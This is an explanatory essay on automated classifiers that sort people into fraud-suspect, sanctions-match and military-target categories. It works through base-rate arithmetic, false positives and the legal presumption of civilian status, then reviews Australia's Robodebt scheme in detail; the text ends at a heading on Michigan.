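# Letting automated classifiers decide who counts as a fraud suspect, a sanctions match or a lawful target

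## What a harm-licensing category is and how machines assign people to one

Governments, banks and armed forces sort people into legal and administrative categories, and they now leave much of the sorting to computers. Most of these categories have little effect on the people in them. If a tax office puts someone in the wrong income band, it sends the wrong bill and later corrects it. A few categories are more dangerous because their members lose a protection that everyone else keeps. A benefits agency may stop a fraud suspect's income, a bank must freeze the account of a person on a sanctions list, and a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy combatant.

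A harm-licensing category is a group of people whom law or policy allows others to harm in ways that would otherwise be forbidden. A classifier is any automatic procedure that sorts people or sites into categories, and it can be as simple as a single spreadsheet formula. When a classifier puts the wrong person in a harm-licensing category, the official who stops the payment or the crew that fires the missile can act in good faith and still harm someone the rules protect.

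### The tests for membership

Legislatures usually define welfare fraud as getting a benefit by making a statement the claimant knows to be false, or by deliberately hiding a fact. Fraud suspect is a looser status. The agency that pays the benefit normally sets the threshold for it in internal guidance, such as a discrepancy of a certain size, a tip-off or a risk score. Databases don't record what a claimant intended. They can show that two income figures disagree, but an honest mistake by the claimant, the employer or the agency can produce the same discrepancy. The harm begins at the next payment date, within days or weeks, when the agency suspends the benefit, claims back earlier payments or adds a penalty. A successful appeal can restore the money, with arrears, but not a flat that the claimant lost in the meantime.

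Political bodies, among them the UN Security Council, the Council of the European Union and the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), decide who belongs on sanctions lists. A bank has the narrower task of deciding whether a customer is a listed person. Under US rules, a company is also blocked if listed persons own half of it or more. The harm is a frozen account or a refused loan, and it can happen in seconds because software screens customers while they wait. A passport or date of birth may clear up a mistaken match in an afternoon or in some weeks, but the clearance does not carry over to the next bank, and the seller of a house may not wait for a delayed loan. Firms also have a stronger incentive to avoid missed matches than mistaken ones, because OFAC can fine a firm that unknowingly deals with a listed person, while a firm that turns away the wrong customer usually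 risks much less.

The law on lawful targets is more elaborate, and the harm is irreversible. Its central rule, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer by law-of-war scholars on the 2026 conflict with Iran, explains how the rule applies to people. Members of a state's armed forces are lawful targets at any time by status alone, unless they have surrendered or are captured or wounded. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, for instance by relaying target intelligence or acting as a lookout. Political support or a job in war production is not enough. A civilian can therefore lose protection and later regain it, and the International Committee of the Red Cross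 (ICRC), which publishes the best-known guidance on the point, had to ask whether the same man can be a protected farmer by day and a target at night.

Members of armed groups without uniforms or muster rolls are harder still to classify. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's test with the American one. For the ICRC, a member of such a group becomes a target by taking on a "continuous combat function". Others would count every member. A camp cook can therefore be a lawful target on one reading and a civilian on the other, even if no machine makes an error. Schmitt (2026) explains in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that a building must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. Even when a person or building qualifies as a target, the attacker must call off the strike if the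 expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. Planned strikes leave hours or days for such checks, but strikes on targets that appear suddenly leave far less time.

### Doubt, and the American position

ICRC's *Civilian person* defines civilians, in wars between states, essentially as everyone outside the armed forces, so a person need not do or carry anything to count as one. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian".

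Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the treaty's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand, and that the rule applies only where doubt exists. The United Kingdom limits it further, to cases of "substantial doubt". The rule therefore does not protect a person whose attacker feels no doubt, and a machine's flag with a high score beside it may remove a commander's doubt.

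The United States never joined the Protocol, and from 2015 the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, contained any presumption of civilian status. Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* argued that this was wrong. The Department reversed itself in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that the law protects a person or object from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective.

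The American version is broader than the treaty's because it applies even before doubt arises, but it is also less strict. The manual treats the presumption as the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgment, and a footnote warns against reading courtroom rules of evidence into it. The Department of Defense announcement likewise stressed that commanders may still decide quickly on good-faith assessments. No one knows how much evidence overcomes the presumption. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* post on practical concerns, a military lawyer objected that targeting almost always involves doubt and that advisers could not tell a commander how certain he needed to be. Nasu and Watts, who also dislike the change, regard the presumption's place in customary law as unsettled.

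The 2023 wording appears to stand, since Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, cites the paragraph as current. But according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams whose job was to limit harm to civilians.

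### Kinds of classifier

A computer cannot observe intent or allegiance, and often cannot observe identity, so it uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the category. A flight record might stand in for emigration, a surname for identity, or a phone's movements for membership of an armed group.

The simplest classifier is a rule that someone wrote in advance, such as "flag every claimant who spends more than 28 days abroad". A record match joins two databases through a shared identifier, such as a social security number, and flags people whose entries disagree. It works well when both databases measure the same thing over the same period, but badly when one holds weekly pay and the other annual pay.

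When two records share no identifier, a system that matches by name has to compare strings of letters, and many systems score how similar they are. One common method counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. "Mohammed" becomes "Muhammad" with two changes in eight letters, a similarity of 75 percent. "Marta" becomes "Maria" with one change in five, a similarity of 80 percent. A cut-off low enough to match the two spellings of Mohammed therefore also matches Marta with Maria, which are different names.

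A learned score comes from a statistical model that developers train on past cases with known outcomes. Training sets weights for features such as age, address or number of calls, and the model uses those weights to calculate a score for each new person. A fraud score is therefore based on what past investigators recorded as fraud among the people they chose to investigate.

A language model can classify people from free text such as case notes, letters and transcripts of intercepted calls. An official describes the category in a sentence or two, and the model returns a label, usually with reasons. Nobody needs to collect examples first, so officials can invent a category and apply it to a million people the same day. They can also do this without measuring the error rate. The model generates the reasons as well as the label, and those reasons may not describe what produced the label.

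A system's complexity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Several of the best-known failures involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple division to spread annual income evenly over fortnights, and the American credit bureau TransUnion flagged customers as possible sanctions matches on first and last name alone. The 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may be another example, since a preliminary inquiry blamed an outdated database entry and officials have said AI was unlikely to have played a role.

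### From flag to determination

A flag is a machine's output indicating that someone may belong to the category. A determination is the decision that the person does belong, and it triggers the harm. Military doctrine separates the two, at least in principle. In the targeting process that Just Security describes, analysts propose a target, a review that includes lawyers checks whether it qualifies, and a commander decides separately whether to strike. The duty to verify continues up to the attack.

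A flag can also become a determination without any official making a decision. Suppose a benefits agency's software compares declared income with tax records and finds a gap of 3,000 euros for a woman who worked as a cleaner four years ago. It sends her a letter saying that unless she explains the difference within 21 days, the agency will treat the money as a debt. She may have moved and never see the letter, or she may see it but have no payslips and no way to get them because the cleaning firm has closed. On day 22 the software records the debt and starts to deduct it from her benefit. No official has concluded that the agency overpaid her, let alone that she lied. The agency should have had to show that she belonged in the category, rather than requiring her to show that she did not.

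A lender that declines every applicant with a sanctions flag and then invites complaints lets people contest the flag only after it has acted on it. A person flagged as a military target cannot contest the flag because nobody tells him about it. Any evidence that he is a civilian has to come from the people planning to attack him, so the rules on what they must do when in doubt matter a great deal.

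Having an official review the machine's flag before the determination helps only if the official can learn something that the machine's data lacked and has the time and authority to act on it. Even then, people tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, a tendency known as automation bias.

### The vocabulary of error

Suppose the agency screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 truly belong to the category.

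| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True members | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Non-members | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population that truly belongs to the category, here 2 percent. Sensitivity is the share of members the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90 percent. False positives are people the system flags who do not belong, here the 49 people in the second row. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members the system flags, here 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who truly belong, here 18 of 67, or about 27 percent.

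A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as catching 90 percent of members, as wrongly flagging only 5 percent of everyone else, or as 95 percent accurate, since it sorts 949 people out of 1,000 correctly. A system that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate. A caseworker reviewing a flagged file needs to know that nearly three flags in four are wrong. Concluding from the 90 percent figure that the flagged person is probably guilty is base-rate neglect, which means judging how likely a flag is to be right without considering how rare true members are.

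Systems that produce a score also need a threshold, the score above which they flag a person. With a higher threshold, the same system might flag 12 members and 10 non-members. Precision would double to about 55 percent, but the system would miss 8 of the 20 members. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing between wrongly flagging non-members and missing members, often without saying so.

The number of people wrongly treated as members also depends on what the agency does after flagging them. If it sends its 21-day letter to all 67 people and 16 of the 49 non-members fail to answer, it records 16 debts against people who owe nothing, even if its staff read every reply fairly. The figures in the table can be calculated only if someone knows who the true members are. Agencies mostly investigate the people they flag and not the rest, who number 933 in this example, so they may have a fair idea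 of their precision but very little idea of their sensitivity.

### Category drift

All these figures describe a system at one moment. Category drift is a growing gap between a label and what its creators meant it to cover, and it can happen in three ways. The examples below are invented.

The definition of a category may widen while the penalties attached to it stay the same. For example, an agency might first use "fraud suspect" for claimants who hide a job. The next year managers add people who report a change of address late, and the year after that, anyone with an unexplained deposit above 200 euros. A man whose sister repays him a loan could then be labelled a fraud suspect and face the penalties designed for people who hide a job.

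A fixed definition can wrongly flag more people when the population's behavior changes. For example, an army might flag people as couriers for an armed group if they change SIM cards often and drive between two towns at night. In a district with 50,000 residents and 100 couriers, a false-positive rate of 1 percent means that the rule wrongly flags about 500 people. Then shelling closes the road by day and the phone network begins to fail. Bakers, nurses and displaced families start to drive at night and buy whatever SIM card works. The false-positive rate rises to 6 percent, and the same rule wrongly flags about 3,000 people.

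The record may also be out of date. A sanctions authority takes a shipping broker off its list in March, but a small lender screens its customers against a copy that it bought in January and renews once a year. Its software goes on matching the broker for another ten months. Better matching software would not help him, because the name, date of birth and passport number already match correctly. Target files can also become outdated. A building that an army has left, and has no plans to use again, becomes civilian in law whether or not anyone updates the file.

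## The arithmetic of false positives in rare categories

In the earlier example of a benefits agency, one claimant in fifty belonged to the category, and nearly three flags in four were wrong. Spies and terrorists make up a far smaller share of the populations that governments screen for them. As members become rarer, a larger proportion of flags fall on non-members, even if the classifier stays the same.

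### Bayes' theorem applied to flags

Precision depends on the base rate (b), the sensitivity (s) and the false-positive rate (f). In a population of N people, the classifier flags b × s × N members and (1 − b) × f × N non-members. Divide the true flags by all the flags, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) gives it in the same form, with a hypothesis in place of membership and data in place of the flag. The base rate is the probability that a person belongs to the category before we know whether they were flagged, and precision is that probability once we know they were.

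If 1,000 people in a population of a million belong to a category, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent will flag 900 of them, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 people who don't belong. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, so the classifier's precision is about 8 percent. If 1 person in 10 belonged to the category, the same classifier would flag 90,000 members and 9,000 non-members, and its precision would be about 91 percent.

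| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of true flags falls a thousandfold from the first row to the last, but the number of false flags hardly changes, because non-members are the great majority in every row. A vendor who measures 91 percent precision in a pilot on people already under investigation therefore cannot promise similar precision in the general population.

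Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that clinical psychologists should use a test to classify patients only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They complained that most published tests were difficult or impossible to evaluate this way. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the classifier above falls far short of their standard. It makes 10,090 mistakes (9,990 false flags and 100 missed members), while an official who ignored it and cleared everybody would make 1,000. At 1 in 10, it easily meets the standard, with 19,000 mistakes against 100,000. However, the standard treats a false flag and a missed member as equally bad, which they seldom are.

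### How strong a flag has to be

The theorem is easier to turn round when it is in odds. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999 that a given person is a member, and a flag multiplies those odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (s / f)

The likelihood ratio, s / f, is how many times more likely a flag is for a member than for a non-member. For the classifier above it is 90. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 999 by 90 gives odds of 90 to 999, which is the same 8 percent probability as before.

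Suppose an agency wants 90 percent precision, or odds of 9 to 1, in a category with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The odds before the flag are 1 to 9,999, so the likelihood ratio has to be 9 × 9,999, or about 90,000. If the classifier catches 90 percent of members, it can wrongly flag only about 1 non-member in 100,000, which is a thousandth of a 1 percent false-positive rate. In a city of a million people, it would flag 90 of the 100 members and 10 other people.

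Any future system, however capable, would have to meet the same requirement. Catching more of the members hardly helps, because even a classifier that caught all of them could flag only about 1 non-member in 90,000 and still meet it. Nearly all the improvement has to come from a lower false-positive rate, and errors in the records can limit how far that rate falls. Suppose that 1 non-member in 10,000 has somebody else's incriminating entry in his file, because of a shared name or a mistyped number. That would be about 100 people in the same city. Even a classifier that reads every file perfectly can't tell them from the 90 members whose entries are genuine. If it flags both groups, its precision is about 47 percent, and it can do better only with information from outside the file.

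Proving such a low error rate would also be difficult. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a trial on n people produces no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. To show a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer would have to run the system on 300,000 non-members without any false flags. The developer would also need to be almost certain that all 300,000 were non-members. It is hard to see where a developer would get such a list for a category such as membership of an armed group.

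Combining several sources of evidence is more promising, because the likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply. Two independent tests with a ratio of 90 each have a combined ratio of 8,100, which gives a precision of 45 percent at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Three have a combined ratio of 729,000 and a precision of nearly 99 percent, although all three would flag only 73 percent of members. The tests have to be independent, because a second classifier that relies on the same mistaken entry will repeat the first one's error.

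### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known worked example in security screening concerns the polygraph, or lie detector, which the US Department of Energy used on staff at its laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It shows the results at two thresholds for a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The last row here is calculated from the others.

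| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, investigators must find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who failed. With the second, they investigate only 41 people, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

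These figures are hypothetical and too favorable to the polygraph. The Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner could ask a precise question such as whether the person took a certain file home. Screening questions are vaguer, and the Council concluded that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower.

The National Research Council also worked out what happens when police give the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the threshold, 83 to 98 percent of the suspects who fail are guilty, whereas 95 to 99.5 percent of the employees who fail are innocent of spying. The Council found that the base rate affected the number of false positives per true positive far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold did. This ratio is about 1,000 times higher when 1 person in 1,000 is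 guilty than when 1 in 2 is. Nobody knows the base rate of spying, but a rough upper limit is enough here. The FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and spies would still be very rare if there had been ten times as many.

Such errors have harmed real employees. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years. A commission under the former FBI director William Webster later proposed that the FBI test only the staff who could do the most damage, and claimed that this would minimize the risk of false positives. The Council disagreed in part. Testing fewer people produces fewer false positives in total, but an honest employee who takes the test is as likely to fail it as before.

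The Council also found a widespread, mistaken belief in federal agencies that passing the polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for 15 years. The Council thought that, with the lenient thresholds agencies seemed to use, he might not have been caught before he did considerable damage even if he had taken three tests in that time. It advised agencies, if they used screening tests at all, to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation and never as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors can screen for some rare diseases because they have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive, but there was no such test for people who failed the polygraph.

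### Searching a whole country for terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies considered using data mining, the search for statistical patterns in large databases, to find terrorists before they struck. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that this could not work. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They first considered a test that is right 99 percent of the time for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. If doctors gave it to 300 million Americans, they would find 297,000 of the 300,000 sick people and send nearly three million healthy ones for a biopsy. Terrorists are much rarer than people with such a disease. Jonas and Harper cite the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's estimate that a 99 percent accurate search for the 19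 hijackers would have produced some three million suspects, or roughly 160,000 for each hijacker.

They also doubted that anyone could build a classifier even that good. Retailers have millions of customers to learn from, and card companies have thousands of known frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, each with a different plan, so developers had almost no examples. Flagging whatever looks unusual would not help either, because nearly everyone is unusual in some respect and a terrorist can take care to look ordinary. This part of the argument is weaker now, because a language model can sort people without past cases. The people who deploy it still need past cases to measure how often it is wrong.

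After the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, listed 1,200 Muslims whose records looked suspicious to him. Five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper cite this as a false-positive rate of more than 99 percent, meaning that more than 99 percent of the flags were wrong. The term usually means the share of innocent people who are flagged. The "10 percent error" reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that selects people as targets, could also be read either way.

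Asher's list had 1,195 false positives among 300 million non-members, or about 4 in a million. If the 19 hijackers are the only true members, a hijacker was some 66,000 times more likely than anyone else to be on the list. Asher achieved this very high likelihood ratio only in hindsight, when the attackers and their methods were already known, and the list still held 239 other people for every hijacker.

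Jonas and Harper proposed starting with known suspects instead. American authorities already suspected two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, of links to al-Qaeda. Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory, and some of the hijackers shared flats, phone numbers and a credit card. People who share an address or a card with a known suspect are a small group with a much higher base rate than the general public, so a flag there is much more likely to be right.

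Taipale (2007) disputed their paper in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, arguing that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that audit records and other safeguards could keep those tools under familiar forms of oversight. The arithmetic only partly settles that disagreement. It rules out treating each of Asher's 1,200 people as a terrorist, but officials could still use such a list to decide whose visa application to read first, as long as being on it did very little harm to an innocent person.

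### Deriving a threshold from the costs

How sure an official should be before acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let W be the cost of wrongly harming a non-member and M the cost of missing a member, and suppose that the person in front of the official has a probability p of belonging. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, since it is a mistake only if the person does not belong. Holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when p is greater than

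threshold = W / (W + M)

If harming someone wrongly and missing a real case are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful harm is ten times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. A threshold of 99 percent implies that a wrongful harm is 99 times as bad as a missed case.

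The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how an agency's practice weighs the two kinds of error. Suppose an agency acts on every flag from the classifier in the first example, which has a precision of 8 percent. It harms 9,990 non-members to reach 900 members, which is worthwhile only if missing a member is at least 11 times as bad as harming a non-member. This reverses Blackstone's preference. Few agencies would defend such a ratio in public, but an agency that acts on every flag has adopted it, even if nobody there has calculated it.

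A threshold of this kind applies to each person's own probability, not to the group's average. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 people, of whom 900 have a 95 percent chance of belonging to the category and 100 have a 55 percent chance. Precision for the whole group is 91 percent, which seems to satisfy Blackstone's ratio, but the last 100 people are only slightly more likely than not to belong. An agency that reports only its overall precision would not notice them.

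The harm from a false positive also depends on what the agency does with the flag. Jonas and Harper point out that companies willingly send advertisements to lists on which more than 90 percent of the names are wrong, because each mistake wastes only about a dollar and a moment of someone's time. A benefits agency might reasonably telephone a claimant because of a flag that could never justify stopping her income. The National Research Council similarly says that rejecting a nuclear physicist by mistake probably harms both the applicant and the employer more than rejecting a baggage screener, who can more easily find other work and is easier to replace.

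The Council nevertheless advised against calculating a threshold for polygraph screening in this way. It saw no scientific basis for putting some of the consequences on a single scale, and it thought reasonable people could disagree about, for example, how to weigh morale at a national laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. These objections are a good reason to distrust a precise figure for W or M, but a weaker reason to leave the ratio unexamined, because officials have to set a threshold and anyone reviewing it can work out the ratio it implies.

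### How people misread a flag

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told some participants that the sketches came from a group made up mostly of engineers, and others that the group was mostly lawyers. Both sets of participants gave much the same answers. They judged by how well the sketch fitted their idea of an engineer and largely ignored the proportion of engineers in the group.

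Doctors make a similar mistake with test results. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, if its prevalence is 1 in 1,000 and the test's false-positive rate is 5 percent. According to *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice*, a 2011 New England Journal of Medicine blog post, 27 of the 60 answered 95 percent, and only 11 gave the correct answer, about 2 percent. The chance is that low because, among 1,000 people, the test flags about 50 healthy people along with the one who is sick.

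In a study published in 2014, researchers from Harvard and MIT put essentially the same problem to 61 students and doctors at a Boston hospital and found little change. WGBH's *doctors muddled statistical knowledge may harm patients* (2015) reported that 47 of the 61 were wrong. The most common answer was again 95 percent, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, and only 6 of the 25 senior doctors answered correctly.

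These participants were given the base rate. People who have to estimate it themselves can go wrong before they see any flag. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, asked how likely various cancers were before any test. For breast cancer the median answer was 10 percent, while the evidence supported 0.2 percent. An official who made the same mistake about the rate of fraud would expect 91 percent of flags from the classifier described above to be right, when only about 15 percent would be.

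Some psychologists reply that the usual questions make people look worse at this than they are. Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, gave Casscells's question to 25 Stanford undergraduates, and 3 answered correctly. They then reworded it using counts of people, called natural frequencies. One American in 1,000 has the disease, and 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive. With this wording, 19 of 25 answered correctly, and the share rose to 92 percent when participants also drew a picture of the numbers. However, the new wording also stated that the test catches everyone who is sick, which the original had left out.

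Working doctors also do better with counts than with probabilities. Clinicians given the figures as probabilities find the right answer only about 10 percent of the time, often because they mistake sensitivity for precision, according to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46 percent of the physicians they tested got the right answer with counts.

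Later research suggests that presenting figures as counts instead of probabilities helps less than it first seemed. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which counts raised the success rate from 4 percent to 24 percent, so three quarters of participants still failed. In their own experiment, many people who received counts turned them back into probabilities and got lost in the calculation.

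Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby believe that the mind evolved to handle counts of things people had encountered. Others think that counts make it easier to see that only a small share of the people who test positive are sick. Either explanation would be a reason to show officials counts. Fenwick and colleagues add that training and diagrams improve people's answers, and that some people with mathematical training do well even with probabilities.

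An agency could apply this by printing a sentence on each flagged file, such as "Of the last 100 people flagged like this, 8 belonged to the category." The agency would first have to investigate a sample of its flags thoroughly enough to know which were right. A match score of 95 percent on the same file could lead readers to make the same mistake as the Harvard doctors.

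## What inquiries and courts found about automated welfare fraud decisions

In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, welfare agencies spent years turning automated flags into debts or fraud findings before courts, journalists and parliaments made them review those decisions. The resulting records show in detail how the systems worked and why officials kept them running, but are far less complete on how many of the accused had done anything wrong.

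### Income averaging in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Benefits such as unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants reported each fortnight's earnings to Centrelink, the department's benefits office. The tax office held only the totals that employers declared, often for a whole financial year. The department's software divided each total evenly over the fortnights it covered. If the result was higher than what the claimant had reported, the software flagged a possible overpayment.

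For example, a woman might earn A$20,800 from July to December, then lose her job and claim benefit from January to June. She correctly tells Centrelink that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. But the software divides the A$20,800 on her employer's annual return by 26 and treats her as earning A$800 every fortnight, so it finds A$10,400 of undeclared income. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, which simplifies the real rules, she is charged A$350 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$4,550. A 10 percent penalty brings the bill to A$5,005.

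If the employer had given the dates she worked, the same division would have produced A$1,600 for each fortnight of work, nothing for the rest, and no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose pay varied. Someone who earned A$1,200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next averages A$600, so the software would treat A$600 as undeclared income in the second. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report on the scheme, points out that averaging also worked badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

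The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. According to the overview by the Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reproduced in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff picked the 20,000 or so files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They then contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt removed the compliance officer from most cases and extended the search to 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years. By the end of 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

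Officials seem to have assumed that the unexamined discrepancies involved debts on the same scale as the examined ones. The Commission thought it more likely that most of the money had already been found in the earlier reviews. A vendor who extrapolates from a pilot on known suspects makes the same mistake.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Centrelink wrote to claimants when its income figures differed from the tax office's. If a claimant did not explain the difference, the software used averaged income to raise a debt. The department could then recover the money by deducting it from current benefits, taking tax refunds and using debt collectors.

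Claimants found it hard to explain the difference because the letters concerned jobs from up to five years earlier, and the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Claimants who logged in could also make matters worse. If a woman correctly confirmed that she had earned A$20,800 that year, the software averaged it, and nobody had warned her beforehand.

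In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of claimants made contact. By late January 2017, according to the department's figures, 76 percent of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all. The department treated silence as confirmation of the debt. But silence is evidence of an overpayment only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who don't. If the letter went to an old address, both groups are equally likely to stay silent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agency has learned nothing about the debt. In 2025, Britain's tax authority similarly stopped child benefit for parents with no recorded return flight and left them to prove that they still lived in the country.

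The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first class-action settlement.

### The warnings

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

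By January 2017 newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister explaining why averaging gave wrong answers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. Officials gave him a new legal opinion in favor of averaging, and when he pressed them for the 2014 advice, they untruthfully told him that the scheme had since changed. He reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers quoted his report against their critics for the next two years.

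Murphy counted about 29 decisions up to the end of May 2017 in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. The department did not appeal. It corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department that had asked for the advice never had it finalized.

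The scheme ended only after two claimants went to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. But the government also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. In November, the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded the second case.

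### Blame and compensation

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It traced the scheme to a search for budget savings and to a minister, Scott Morrison, who had presented himself as a "welfare cop". The government sought A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from the package that included the scheme. The Commission found that Morrison, later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for new legislation had been dropped from the proposal.

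It took several years and more than one body to work out how much officials knew. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was illegal, and quoted the maxim that one should usually prefer a stuff-up to a conspiracy as an explanation. The Commission then released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Based on those documents, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, thought the case for deliberate or reckless misuse of public office was considerably stronger, especially for the period after the start of 2017.

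The Royal Commission had referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The latter's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence and the law barred the use of key admissions in a criminal trial.

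The government had already refunded the money it collected and paid A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Most eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, or ask for an individual assessment, which may pay more. Relatives can also claim if they suffered psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt contributed. About 125,000 claimants have registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than a decade after some of the letters were sent.

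### How Michigan's software found fraud

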